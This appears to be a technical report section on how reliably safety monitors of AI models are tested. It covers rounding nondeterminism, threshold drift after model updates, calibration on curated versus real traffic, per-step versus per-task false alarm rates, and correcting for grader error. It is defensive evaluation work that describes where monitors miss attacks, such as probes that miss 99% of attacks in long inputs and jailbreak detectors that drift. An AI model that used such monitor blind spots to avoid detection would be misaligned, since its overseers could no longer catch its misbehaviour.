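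The false positive rate at the fixed threshold was also uncertain, somewhere between about 1% and 11%. Robin and colleagues warn against giving the interval for the detection rate without this second one. A monitor's test report makes the same omission if it gives an error bar for the detection rate at a fixed threshold but none for the false positive rate.

### Rounding and batch size

Even with the same cases and the same threshold, a monitor may not give exactly the same scores twice. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101.

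A graphics processor that runs a language model usually handles several requests together in a batch. The batch size can change the order in which the processor adds numbers, which can change how the results are rounded. A transcript's score may therefore depend slightly on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. Setting the model's temperature to zero makes it always pick the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), which removes deliberate randomness but not these rounding differences.

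*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect on probes. It covered three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, and three number formats, one 32-bit and two 16-bit. Khatri trained 768 probes to recognise positive film reviews or spam messages, using activations from one configuration for each probe, then tested them on activations from the others. The probes read the last token of the prompt or the 5th, 10th or 20th generated token.

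For a subset of the probes, Khatri also compared verdicts case by case between pairs of runs. When the probe read the prompt, which was identical in both runs, 0.076% of verdicts changed. In the 32-bit format, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

For generated text, however, 2.8% of all verdicts changed at the 20th token. The rate was 0.15% where the two runs had generated the same tokens at the points Khatri recorded, and 12.9% where the text had diverged.

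The divergence starts when two candidates for the next token are almost tied. A tiny rounding difference can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different token. With the coarser 16-bit format, changing only the batch size altered the first generated token in 2.1% of cases and the 20th in 25%. The probe is then applied to a different text, and a changed verdict may be correct for that text.

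The figure for identical prompts is the better guide for a test that uses stored transcripts. With 100 planted cases, about one verdict would change in every 13 repeats of the test. When the AI system attempts the planted tasks again, small rounding differences can lead to different transcripts, and the monitor's results will vary more.

Khatri tested probes on an easier task than many monitors perform. The probes separated two common classes with high accuracy, so most cases were far from the boundary. Khatri expects safety probes, which operate at low false positive rates on harder cases, to be more sensitive. Production systems also use larger and more irregular batches. One model failed in one of the 16-bit formats because its activations exceeded the format's range and became invalid numbers, so Khatri excluded those runs. A deployed monitor would need to detect such values and leave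 them unscored.

*Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) found the same concentration near the boundary in text classifiers. When batching changed in the coarser 16-bit format, the label changed for 30.6% of inputs whose top two labels were less than 0.01 apart in probability, but for only 0.18% of inputs with a gap of 0.25 or more. Probabilities sometimes moved a lot even when the label stayed the same. The largest movement, 0.567, occurred among the inputs with the widest gaps, where no label changed. A monitor with a strict alarm threshold compares a score with that threshold rather than simply picking the most probable label, so a case could cross the threshold even if its most probable label did not change.

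### Why averages hide changed verdicts

In Khatri's experiment, the AUROC moved by at most 0.05 percentage points on average, and the catch rate at a 1% false positive rate by at most 0.34. Accuracy at the 20th token moved by 0.31 points, although nine times as many verdicts had changed, because accuracy depends only on how many verdicts are correct and not on which ones.

Suppose a monitor catches 92 of 100 planted cases. On a second run, it misses three that it caught before and catches three that it missed. The count is still 92, but six verdicts have changed. If the monitor loses b catches and gains c, the count changes by c − b while b + c verdicts change. When each change is equally likely to go either way, the net change is typically about the square root of the number of changed verdicts. In Khatri's data for the 20th token, 6,671 verdicts changed in one direction and 6,813 in the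 other, a net change of 142.

This cancelling makes a test that checks only a total less sensitive to changes in individual verdicts. With 100 planted cases and verdicts that change at the rate Khatri found for identical prompts, the count would typically move by about 0.3 catches between repeats, compared with 2.7 when new cases are drawn. Rounding alone is therefore unlikely to explain a drop from 92 to 84 on stored transcripts, but it could still change the test result for a monitor that scored exactly 90.

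Individual verdicts matter when a requirement covers particular cases, such as a past incident that the monitor must always catch. They also matter when developers compare the misses from two runs. The developers will find new misses in the second run even if nothing has changed, and may spend time explaining them.

Language models that write out their reasoning before judging can vary far more than probes. *Behind Aggregate Scores* found that 21.2% of a judge's outcomes changed on an identical rerun. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one of the models being compared and 49 towards the other, and the average score moved by about one point out of 100. That was enough to move the model from 11th to 7th on a leaderboard of 28, and it returned to 11th in a third unchanged run. Under a rule requiring a place in the top ten, the model would have failed, passed and failed again.

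Where the judge had a clear preference, about 5% of outcomes changed, compared with 43.4% where it had called a tie. Versions of the judge that reasoned first changed 18% to 21% of their outcomes on a rerun, while versions that returned only a label changed 2% to 7%. This may be partly because longer reasoning has more points where a near-tie between possible next words can change the text that follows. The label-only versions were not necessarily better judges, since a judge can consistently repeat a wrong answer. One of them called a tie on 43.5% of prompts, compared with 18.5% for the standard version.

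### When repeated runs agree

Repeating a judgement and taking the majority reduces this variation, with diminishing returns. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single trial matched the majority verdict from 50 trials 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took about three trials on average, and 95% took 11. Borderline questions needed the most repeats, so a developer with a limited budget could save repeats for cases near the threshold. The majority can still be wrong, because extra trials will not correct an error that the judge makes consistently.

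Whole evaluations can also be unstable. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) ran four fixed scenarios ten times each and called a scenario stable if at least eight runs gave the same verdict. Only one of the four was stable. Ten runs are enough to tell a mostly consistent result from a mixed one, but too few to measure small differences.

Pass-or-fail verdicts can also stay the same when scores vary between runs. In *ProductWebBench*, a test of how well AI agents modify websites, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 15 pairings of a task and a model three times each at temperature zero. The graded score, on a scale up to 1, had an average standard deviation of 0.093, nearly twice the researchers' target of 0.05. The pass-or-fail verdict was the same in all three runs for every pairing.

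The pass requirement explains much of this. To pass a task outright, an agent must complete every stage, satisfy all 19 final checks and never break something that worked earlier. The 13 models passed 49% to 62% of the checks on average. A typical run therefore fails about seven to ten checks, and passing one or two more or fewer still leaves it far from an outright pass. Those small differences do change the graded score, which gives credit for partial progress.

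Fifteen stable pairings are weak evidence that verdicts near the pass mark would be stable. Only 198 of 8,737 runs (2.3%) in the main experiment passed outright. If every run passed at random with that probability, there would be about a 36% chance that the three verdicts matched within every one of 15 sets, nearly always because every run had failed.

Each repeat included the agent's work on the website as well as the checks, so the variation in the graded score could come from differences in the agent's changes, instability in the checks, or both. Rerunning only the checks on a saved website would separate these causes, but Wu and colleagues had not yet done that experiment.

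## Score shifts after model updates and changes in traffic

An update to the model that a probe reads, or a change in the traffic, can move most scores in the same direction. Rounding moves some scores slightly up and others slightly down, so the totals hardly change. When most scores rise, a threshold that used to raise an alarm on 1% of harmless cases may raise one on 5% or 15%, even if the monitor ranks problem cases above harmless ones as well as before.

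### When every score moves together

Suppose the scores of harmless cases are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of problem cases are normally distributed with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. An alarm threshold of 2.326 gives a false positive rate of 1% and catches 37% of the problem cases. Then an update adds 0.3 to every score. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 2.026, so the false positive rate rises to 2.1% and the detection rate to 49%.

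The AUROC stays at 0.92 because the order of the scores is the same as before. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the order either. The table shows the effect of three such changes on a fixed threshold of 2.326.

| Change to every score | False positive rate | Detection | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 37% | 0.92 |
| Add 0.3 | 2.1% | 49% | 0.92 |
| Subtract 0.3 | 0.4% | 27% | 0.92 |
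| Multiply by 1.3 | 3.7% | 58% | 0.92 |

The direction of the shift determines which requirement the monitor fails. If scores shift upward, the monitor may exceed its limit on false alarms while catching more planted cases. If they shift downward, it raises fewer false alarms but may catch too few planted cases to pass. In a test that contains only planted cases, an upward shift looks like an improvement and a downward shift looks like a loss of ability.

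Strict thresholds are more sensitive to such shifts, at least in relative terms. If scores follow a standard normal distribution, adding 0.3 to every score multiplies the false positive rate by 1.8 for a threshold set at 5%, by 2.1 for one set at 1%, and by 2.6 for one set at 0.1%. The tail of the distribution thins out proportionally faster further from the mean, so the same shift pushes proportionally more cases over a stricter threshold.

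*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) demonstrated a larger shift on artificial scores. Adding a constant to the scores left the AUROC unchanged to within machine precision, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 73.5% to 55.0%, not far above chance.

### Frozen thresholds after model updates

Shire and Kim measured how often this happens with real models. They trained each probe on an older model's activations for 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set the threshold to give 1% false alarms on separate harmless prompts. Then they ran the test prompts through the newer model without changing the probe or threshold. So that the result wouldn't depend on a single calibration set, they redivided the harmless prompts into calibration and test sets 1,000 times and averaged the results.

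The experiment covered 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters. The first phase had seven updates. Six of these replaced a base model, trained only to continue text, with a version trained to follow instructions, and the seventh replaced the Llama 3 base model with Llama 3.1. Shire and Kim repeated two of the seven on a second dataset, giving nine results. The second phase had nine updates, mostly of models that already followed instructions. Four were new releases and five were successive steps in training.

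The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine first-phase results. In the second phase, it at least doubled in two of the nine results, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between those limits in the other six. The table shows seven of the 18 results, four from the first phase followed by three from the second.

| Update | False positive rate multiplied by | Detection before | Detection after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
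|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% | 42.7% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first instruction-trained version | 5.9 | 71.0% | 89.8% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
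| OLMo 2 7B, next training step | 1.05 | 82.9% | 83.7% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

The first row is the rise from 1.01% to 15.12%. The multiplier is an average over the 1,000 divisions of the data, so it differs a little from the ratio of those two rates. If the scores had been normally distributed and had only moved upwards, a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations would have been enough to cause this rise. The AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 results. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) counted a probe as seriously damaged if its AUROC dropped by at least 0.05 or ended below 0.70, and none of the 18 came close to either limit.

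Detection rose in all ten results where the false positive rate at least doubled. After these updates, a test with planted cases would have been easier to pass, even though reviewers would have received at least twice as many false alarms. In the last row of the table, false alarms fell by about 95%, which a team might have welcomed, but the probe caught half as many harmful prompts as before. This was the only result of its kind, so it is weak evidence of how often updates make a monitor too lenient.

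Four of the ten doublings are uncertain, because in each the range that held 95% of the 1,000 multipliers included values below 2. Hardware explains almost none of the movement, since running one Mistral model on a different type of graphics processor changed its false positive rate by less than 0.3% of its original value. When Shire and Kim replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, the rate still at least doubled in seven of the nine first-phase results.

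With thresholds set for 5% false alarms, the rate at least doubled in five of the 18 results and again fell to less than half in one. Another five results had at least doubled at the 1% setting but not at 5%. Their multipliers were 2.1 to 3.2 at 1% and 1.6 to 1.8 at 5%, roughly as expected from the thinning tail. These smaller multipliers don't make the looser setting safe. On the dataset that all seven first-phase updates shared, Shire and Kim found that the threshold missed its target by clearly more after the update than before for two updates at 1% and six at 5%. Shifts are easier to see at 5% because those thresholds are less noisy to begin with, but the researchers found that this did not explain the whole difference.

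An overall false positive rate can also hide a large change for one kind of harmless prompt. XSTest, a public test set, includes 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe requests. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's overall false positive rate was 1.2 times its old value, but the probe raised 2.2 times as many alarms on these prompts. After the Mistral update in the first row of the table, a probe at one of the middle layers raised alarms on 48% of these prompts, up from 5%.

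### Why the two phases are hard to compare

The experiment can't establish that updates to a finished chat model are safer than the step from a base model to a chat model, because the two phases also differed in other ways. In the first phase, both models read the bare prompt, and the probe averaged activations over all of it. In the second, the instruction-trained models read the prompt in their own chat format, and the probe averaged activations over the user's message only. The datasets and the size of the calibration sets also differed. Shire and Kim selected the second-phase updates by a rule they had fixed in advance, but had no such rule for the first phase.

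Format could also account for some of the second-phase changes. In three of the nine updates, the model's input text changed along with its weights, for example because the new release added a default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message). Both second-phase doublings were among these three. When the probe read only the last position of the formatted prompt, neither update produced a doubling, and one produced a fall to less than half. That version of the probe also used different layers, so the reading position may not be the only reason for the difference. A release can change the prompt format and the model's configuration as well as its weights, and a monitor's probe scores depend on all three.

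Shire and Kim tested the effect of training data in a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned one Mistral base model (trained it further on a small dataset) with either general instructions or a safety dataset, for the same number of steps. The prompts and their format stayed the same throughout. The false positive rate missed its target by about five and a half times as much after safety training as after general training, measured on a logarithmic scale and averaged over layers. After just 25 steps, the rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target with the safety data and 1.6 times its target with the general instructions.

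For each dataset, the error was largest after 25 training steps and smaller after 100 and 400. Shire and Kim's interpretation is that the safety data moved the model's representation of harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. They had only one training run per dataset. Still, the result is awkward for developers, because an update intended to make a model safer may be the kind that shifts its monitor's scores.

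### How the mean and the spread change

Most of the changes in Shire and Kim's false positive rates come down to two properties of the harmless scores, their mean and their standard deviation. Their two-moment model takes each harmless score x from before the update and moves it to

x′ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀,

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it. The share of moved scores at or above the threshold is the modelled false positive rate. Because the formula slides and stretches the actual scores, it keeps the shape of the old distribution and doesn't assume that it was normal.

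The spread of scores matters because stretching a distribution moves its outlying scores the furthest, and at a strict threshold only those scores affect the false positive rate. For the normal harmless scores from earlier, with the threshold at 2.326, raising the mean to 0.3 gives a false positive rate of 2.1%. Raising the standard deviation to 1.2 instead gives 2.6%, and doing both gives 4.6%. When the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.2, the score of a harmless case 2.3 standard deviations above the mean increases by 0.46.

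Shire and Kim registered their predictions for the second phase before any of its test scores existed. Their two-moment model predicted the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 combinations of update and layer, compared with 46 for a simpler model that shifted only the mean and not the spread. Many of these combinations were easy to predict because the rate had hardly changed. Among the 22 where it had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the two-moment model was close in 17 and the simpler one in 9.

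The model can explain these changes only after the fact, because it requires the scores that the same test prompts received after the update. It does suggest that the updates slid and stretched the scores, which leaves harmless cases in the same order. If problem scores move in a similar way, the AUROC changes little. Fitting a new probe to the updated model supports this reading, because it improved the AUROC by a median of only 0.002, which means the old probe still captured nearly all that a new one could.

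### From test prompts to real traffic

Scores can shift by as much when the model and the monitor both stay the same, because the harmless cases in deployment differ from those in the calibration set. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. With Llama-2 as the chat model, the jailbreak detector MTK stayed close to that rate on other Dolly prompts. On ToxicChat, a dataset of prompts from real users, its false positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model.

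The small calibration set was not the main cause. The researchers estimated that chance alone could push the rate to about 9%, but most combinations of detector and chat model had higher rates. Thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat prompts also gave lower rates than those set on Dolly.

The curated prompts scored lower than the ones real users wrote, which put the threshold too low for real traffic. For MTK, part of the reason may be that 300 of its 800 harmless reference prompts also came from Dolly, so the calibration prompts resembled the reference prompts. But windowed perplexity, which uses no reference prompts, had false positive rates of 12% to 17% on ToxicChat. On WildChat, a second set of real conversations, the false positive rate was above 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model. Removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

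The detector's measured detection rate also depends on which harmless prompts are used to set the threshold. On Llama-2, with a threshold set on Dolly prompts, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of jailbreak prompts across the twelve families. The false positive rate at that threshold was about 5% on Dolly but 23.6% on ToxicChat. Setting the threshold on ToxicChat prompts lowered the false positive rate on ToxicChat to 5.4%, but average detection fell to 57.0%. A monitor could therefore pass a test on curated prompts and then fail one on real traffic, and the earlier pass would be the misleading result.

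Moving between related subjects can have a similar effect. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) studied probes that look for breaches of written rules in 20 domains, including data protection, healthcare and finance. They fitted a probe and a threshold in each domain and applied both to every other domain, giving 380 pairings. The probes ranked examples almost as well in other domains as in their own, with an average AUROC of 0.943 across domains and 0.952 within a domain. No pairing scored below 0.79.

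The thresholds transferred less reliably between domains. A threshold set to give 5% false alarms in its own domain had a median false alarm rate of 7% in other domains, which many developers would accept, but the 95th percentile was between 26% and 31%. Some domains had as few as 16 pairs of test cases, so noise probably contributes to the extremes. The problem was hard to see in average accuracy, which fell only from 90.3% to 88.0% across domains when the threshold was midway between the two classes. In the worst cases, accuracy was 55.6%.

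A threshold that raises no alarms on its calibration set can still raise many on new legitimate traffic. Xiao applied one of the classifiers for copied text to replies written by AI email agents, with a threshold meant to allow at most three alarms on 192 legitimate replies. The four highest scores were tied, so the threshold ended up just above them and raised no alarms. Xiao then tested it on 192 other legitimate replies, which used new request templates and new formats for the source text. The classifier raised alarms on 15 (7.8%) when GPT-6 Luna had written the replies and on 69 (35.9%) when GPT-6.1 Sol had.

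If the 192 calibration replies were independent, the absence of alarms would normally be good evidence that the true alarm rate was below about 1.6%, but only for replies of the same kind. In an earlier experiment, where the calibration and test replies shared templates, the test replies raised no alarms either. In the later one, templates and source formats changed together, so Xiao couldn't tell which was responsible for the difference. Half of the replies were to requests that explicitly allowed quotation or reuse of a template, and these are bound to be difficult for a classifier that detects copied text.

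### When the signal is lost

In principle, a developer can undo a shift that affects all scores equally by moving the threshold by the same amount. If every score in the opening example falls by 0.3, lowering the threshold by 0.3 restores both the 1% false positive rate and the 37% detection rate.

Now suppose that the harmless scores stay the same and the mean of the problem scores falls from 2 to 1. The false positive rate is still 1%, so the change can't be detected from harmless traffic alone. Detection falls from 37% to 9%, and the AUROC falls to 0.76. To restore 37% detection, the developer would have to lower the threshold to 1.326, which would raise the false positive rate to 9%. No threshold can achieve both of the old rates, because the scores now distinguish problem cases from harmless ones less well.

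Varshney compared the two kinds of change, again with artificial data. A new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy after a large common shift, but only 17% to 37% after the signal had weakened relative to the noise. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a probe on fine-tuned models, measuring its accuracy at the old threshold, at a threshold reset on harmless prompts, and at the best threshold that labelled cases can identify. The difference in accuracy between the old threshold and the best one is the most that any change of threshold could recover.

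Real updates can also make a probe worse at ranking examples. Duan froze probes for four subjects, including harmful requests and personal information, and applied twelve kinds of update to two models. Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 0.8% to 3.3% of results, depending on the method. Fine-tuning lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of results. Duan did not report false positive rates at frozen thresholds, so the steady AUROCs after quantization don't show that the old thresholds still worked.

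Most of the missing signal was still present in the model after fine-tuning. Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cases and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The model still distinguished the two kinds of prompt but represented the distinction differently, so the old probe was measuring along the wrong direction. Fixing this required a new probe, since a new threshold would not have changed the direction being measured.

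Shire and Kim's own fine-tuning runs lowered the AUROC by a median of about 0.009, compared with 0.037 in Duan's. The two studies used different models, data and tasks, and nobody has yet worked out which of these explains the difference. Developers can't yet assume that fine-tuning will shift the scores without also lowering the AUROC.

A small fall in AUROC can also accompany a large fall in the catch rate at a strict threshold. For Duan's probe for high-stakes situations, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, while the median catch rate at a 1% false positive rate fell by about 12 percentage points. That second figure is noisy because there were at most about 150 harmless test prompts, so one or two of them determine the false positive rate. Shire and Kim saw something similar after the Mistral update with the largest rise in false alarms. Most of the disturbance was a shift in scores,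 but resetting the threshold to a 1% false positive rate did not fully restore the catch rate. The probe then caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update, and 63% on the second dataset, compared with 71%.

Changes in the input can also remove a signal from the score. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes trained with short texts. Probes that averaged over the whole input missed 99% of attacks in long texts. Suppose 20 suspicious tokens each contribute 5 to a score and all other tokens contribute 0. The average is 1 in a text of 100 tokens but 0.01 in a text of 10,000, which is far too small to stand out from ordinary variation. The evidence is still in the activations, but averaging dilutes it. A probe that took the highest average from windows of ten tokens missed only 3%, without any training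 on long texts.

A larger change of subject can reduce a probe's performance to about chance. Sadhu and colleagues found that a probe fitted only to safety data could not recognise breaches of regulations (AUROC 0.55), and one fitted only to regulations could not recognise unsafe content (AUROC 0.48). Random ranking would give about 0.5, so no threshold would make either probe a useful monitor for the other subject.

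Xiao's classifier was in a similar position even before its threshold changed. Its real task was to separate legitimate replies from those that passed a hidden instruction on to later agents. On Luna's replies, its AUROC for this task was 0.64 in the main experiment and 0.41 in the earlier one. At its default threshold, it caught 11 of the 19 replies that passed on a working instruction, but at the stricter threshold it caught only one.

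## Errors in counting and grading

A test's verdict can change even if the alarm threshold and every score stay the same. To turn scores into a verdict, developers decide what counts as one case, combine the counts into a summary figure, label each case as a problem or as harmless, and choose what to do with runs that broke. A mistake in any of these steps can make a sound monitor fail or a poor one pass.

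### Per-step and per-task rates

Suppose the 1,000 harmless cases in the running example are the steps of 100 ten-step tasks. The monitor's ten false alarms are 1% of the steps. If they fall in ten different tasks, 10% of the tasks have a false alarm, but if they all fall in one task, only 1% do. The monitor may therefore meet a 1% limit on steps but exceed the same limit on tasks.

If each step of a harmless task raises an alarm with probability p, independently of the others, then all n steps stay quiet with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm in the task is

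1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Steps in the task | Per-task rate if p = 1% | Per-task rate if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 64.2% |

Steps in the same task are rarely independent. Gao shows that without independence, a per-step alarm rate of p can produce a per-task rate anywhere from p to np, capped at 100%, where n is the number of steps in a task. The per-task rate equals p when a task that raises an alarm does so at every step, and np when no task raises more than one. With p = 5% and ten steps, the range is 5% to 50%. Collecting more steps makes the estimate of p more precise but does not narrow this range. The per-task rate can also rise because agents take on longer tasks, even if the monitor treats each step the same way.

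The same thing happens when a monitor checks one action against many rules. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested models for his company's product, which can block a coding agent's action or ask the user about it. Each model checked proposed actions against 23 rules, such as one about permanently deleting data, and an alarm on any rule interrupted the agent. With one-sentence rules, eight models had false positive rates of 1.2% to 2.7% per rule, but they interrupted 12% to 32% of harmless actions.

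A lower false positive rate per rule did not always mean fewer interruptions. One model had a rate of 2.17% and interrupted 17.1% of harmless actions, while another had a rate of 1.99% and interrupted 28.6%. This is partly because several false alarms can fall on the same action. Beno's per-rule rates also include hazardous actions, on which a model can wrongly report a second violation without interrupting harmless work. The bounds above hold only if both rates come from the same harmless cases.

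Counting by action also makes detection look better. One leading model recognised 89.3% of rule violations but missed only 3.1% of hazardous actions, because the average hazardous action broke about two rules and one alarm was enough to catch it. When Beno added examples and counterexamples to the rules, the model's false positive rate per rule fell from 2.49% to 0.83%, and the number of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 77 to 12 out of 252.

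How a test counts retries can also affect its result. In Gao's test of agents exposed to hidden instructions, each case was ten attempts at the same task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm. A monitor that used only the visible record caught 2 of 38 problem cases at the 5% setting. When Gao counted only the first attempt, the monitor caught 5 of 14. Gao reset the threshold for each count, and more attempts give more chances for a false alarm, which tends to push the threshold up. The two sets of cases also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retries.

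To check whether a reported rate is per step or per task, a reader needs a log that gives the task and step of every alarm and the number of steps in every task. The reader can then calculate both rates. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends publishing both, because an agent can look safe on average per step and still have rare tasks that go badly wrong.

### The mix of problem and harmless cases

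F1 combines catches, misses and false alarms into one number:

F1 = 2 × catches / (2 × catches + misses + false alarms).

Harmless cases that raise no alarm do not appear in the formula for F1, so F1 depends on how many harmless cases the test contains. The table shows how F1 changes as problem cases become rarer in tests of 100,000 cases, for a monitor that catches 99% of problem cases and raises no alarm on 99% of harmless ones.

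| Problem cases | Catches | Misses | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 49,500 | 500 | 500 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 100 | 900 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 990 | 10 | 990 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 99 | 1 | 999 | 0.17 |

With a pass mark of 0.9, this monitor passes the first two tests and fails the other two, although both of its rates are the same in all four. This could happen after a developer improves an AI system. If the system cheats less often on the test tasks, the test contains fewer problem cases and the monitor's F1 falls.

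F1 can also overstate how well a monitor works. If 90% of the cases are problems, a monitor that raises an alarm on every case gets an F1 of 0.95.

To compare models that misbehave at different rates, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI multiply the true positive rate by the true negative rate (the share of harmless cases that raise no alarm). They call the product g-mean² because it is the square of the geometric mean of the two rates. For the monitor in the table, it is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 in every row. A monitor that always raises an alarm gets 0, and one that decides by tossing a coin gets 0.25.

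The fall in F1 is still useful to an operator. In the last row of the table, 999 of the 1,098 alarms are false, and reviewers would have to read them all. But this workload is specific to one mix of cases, so it is relevant only if real traffic has a similar mix.

The product may not show which of the two rates is poor. A monitor that catches 90% of problem cases with 1% false alarms scores 0.891, and so does one that catches 99% with 10% false alarms, but the second monitor gives reviewers ten times as many false alarms. In most of Guan and colleagues' tests of misbehaviour, low products came mainly from false alarms rather than misses. The researchers had not calibrated their monitors on ordinary traffic and expected fewer false alarms there.

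Publishing the separate rates solves this problem. *Value Leakage* (2026), which tests whether language models' own values affect their answers, reports them for a version of the product. The true negative rates were close to 1 for every model, so the differences between models came mostly from their detection rates.

A product also needs enough cases of both kinds. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) describes a test with only 15 cases in one of its harmless groups. The monitor raised an alarm on all 15, which would have made the product 0, but the 95% confidence interval for the true negative rate went up to 20.4%. The paper therefore reports no value. The product would have been 0.82 with the true negative rate from a related version of the test. *OwlSight* likewise gives no value for a set that contains only one kind of case.

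The four counts in the running example's first table (catches, misses, false alarms and harmless cases without an alarm) are enough to calculate either summary and to tell whether a drop came from a change in the monitor's rates or in the proportion of problem cases.

### Errors by the grader

Those counts depend on labels from a grader, which may be a person, a program or another language model. When a label is wrong, the test can count a monitor's correct judgement as an error. In two of Guan and colleagues' sabotage tests, the monitor often raised an alarm on an agent that had attempted the sabotage and failed. The labels treated these cases as harmless, so the alarms counted as false. In the tests where an agent's actions or final output determined whether it had misbehaved, the only misses the researchers found also seemed to come from wrong labels, except in one group of tasks that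 were impossible because tools or information were missing. When a monitor's score is close to the pass mark, one wrong label can determine whether it passes.

Even a grader that is an ordinary program can be wrong, or become wrong later. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited 89 tasks that test AI agents on the command line and found problems in 28. In 12 of these, something outside the task, such as a software package or website, had changed since the task's release. A developer can detect many such changes by rerunning a solution known to be correct. Repairs, mainly to the checking program, raised the pass rates of five tasks from at most 15% to over 50%, because the program had been rejecting valid solutions.

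If the grader's error rates are known, their effect on a measured failure rate is easy to calculate. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, consider a developer who wants to show that a language model's true failure rate is below a limit α. The grader flags a share TPR of real failures and a share FPR of sound responses. If the true failure rate is exactly α, the share of responses that the grader flags is

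α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.

Suppose the limit is a 2% failure rate, and the grader flags 90% of real failures and 5% of sound responses. Among 10,000 responses from a model exactly at the limit, 200 are real failures and 9,800 are sound. The grader flags 180 of the failures and 490 of the sound responses, so the judged failure rate is 6.7%. A developer who compared this figure with the 2% limit would fail the model. Even a model with no real failures would have a judged failure rate of about 5%, so no model could be expected to pass.

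A lenient grader causes the opposite error. If it flags half of the real failures and no sound responses, a model that fails 3% of the time appears to fail 1.5% of the time and passes. The same arithmetic applies to a monitor when developers use its alarm rate to estimate how often an AI system misbehaves.

The formula gives the wrong answer if someone confuses which outcome counts as positive. Feng and colleagues label an incorrect response 1, so their true positive rate is the share of real failures that the grader flags. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates accuracy instead, so its true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts. Under that convention, the example grader has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 10%. Putting those numbers into the formula with a 2% failure limit gives 11.7% instead of the correct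 6.7%.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Developers can also work backwards from the judged failure rate, p, to estimate the true one:

true failure rate ≈ (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example, this is (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 2%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction and traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the grader's two rates are close together, because the formula then divides by a small number.

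When failures are rare, a small error in estimating the grader's false positive rate also has a large effect on the estimated failure rate. If the true false positive rate is 5% but the developers believe it is 6%, the estimated failure rate drops from 2% to 0.8%. If they believe it is 4%, the estimate rises to 3.1%. With 100 sound responses labelled by people, the standard error of a 5% rate is about 2 percentage points, so errors of this size would be common.

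*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured its grader's error rates and corrected for them. The grader, GPT-5.4, decided whether pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On a labelled set, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 others. The researchers used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs, and included the uncertainty in both rates in their confidence intervals. The correction assumes that the grader is equally accurate across all the pairs.

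Feng and colleagues turn the correction into a pass-or-fail test. People label a small set of responses, which gives estimates of the grader's two rates, and the grader labels a much larger set. The model passes only if the judged failure rate is below a cut-off somewhat stricter than α′. For a 5% risk of wrongly passing a model at the limit, the cut-off is

α′ − 1.645 × √[α′(1 − α′)/n + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀].

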